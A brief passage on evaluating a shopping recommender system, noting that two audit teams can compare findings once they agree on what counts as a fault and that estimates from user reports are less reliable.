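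Two teams could also examine the same recommender and compare their findings, if they first agreed on what counts as a fault. Estimates based on user reports would be less reliable, because shoppers rarely notice what a recommender fails to show them.
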